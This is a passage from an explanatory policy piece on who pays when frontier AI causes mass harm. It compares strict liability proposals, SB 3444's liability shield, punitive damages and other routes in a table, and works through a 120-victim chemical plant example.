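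John McGinnis, a law professor who criticizes strict liability, calls it "epistemological arrogance" for courts to presume that they can weigh all the consequences. He fears that strict liability would discourage AI systems whose benefits are large but hard to see (JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026)). The objection has some force for everyday uses of AI, but it is weaker for the narrow set of disasters covered by the Future of Life Institute's model bill. That bill would make developers strictly liable only when a frontier model kills at least 100 people or does comparable damage. It does the opposite of SB 3444 at almost the same threshold. Victims would not have to prove a defect, but they would still have to prove causation, and the developer might still run out of money.

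The punitive damages Weil proposes could coexist with SB 3444, since the bill leaves accidents with fewer than 100 victims under ordinary law. Developers would object that such damages indirectly bring back liability for catastrophes.

### Comparing the routes

| Route | Who decides | How soon | Are victims paid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suit for recklessness | Judge and jury | Often five years or more | Yes, if they can prove what the company knew |
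| Suit against an unshielded customer | Judge and jury | Several years | Yes, up to the customer's insurance and assets |
| State attorney general | Elected official, then a court | About three years in the Meta cases | Seldom directly |
| Federal agency | Appointed officials | Months to years | Rarely, and not for bodily injury |
| European Commission | Appointed officials | Months to years | No |
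| Compensation pool | Legislature sets terms; officials or judges apply them | Months to a few years, if the pool exists beforehand | Yes, but often less than a full tort award |
| Insurers | Private companies | Before the accident | Only if the policyholder is liable |
| Courts abroad | Foreign judges | Several years | Yes, mainly people hurt there |
| Repeal | Legislature | Unpredictable | Usually only people hurt afterward |

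Of these routes, only a compensation pool would pay a large group of victims without a finding of fault, and neither SB 3444 nor the RISE Act would create one. The 120 people injured at the chemical plant would probably have to rely on the logistics company for payment. If it had $50 million in insurance and few other assets, each would receive at most about $417,000 toward a $4 million loss.
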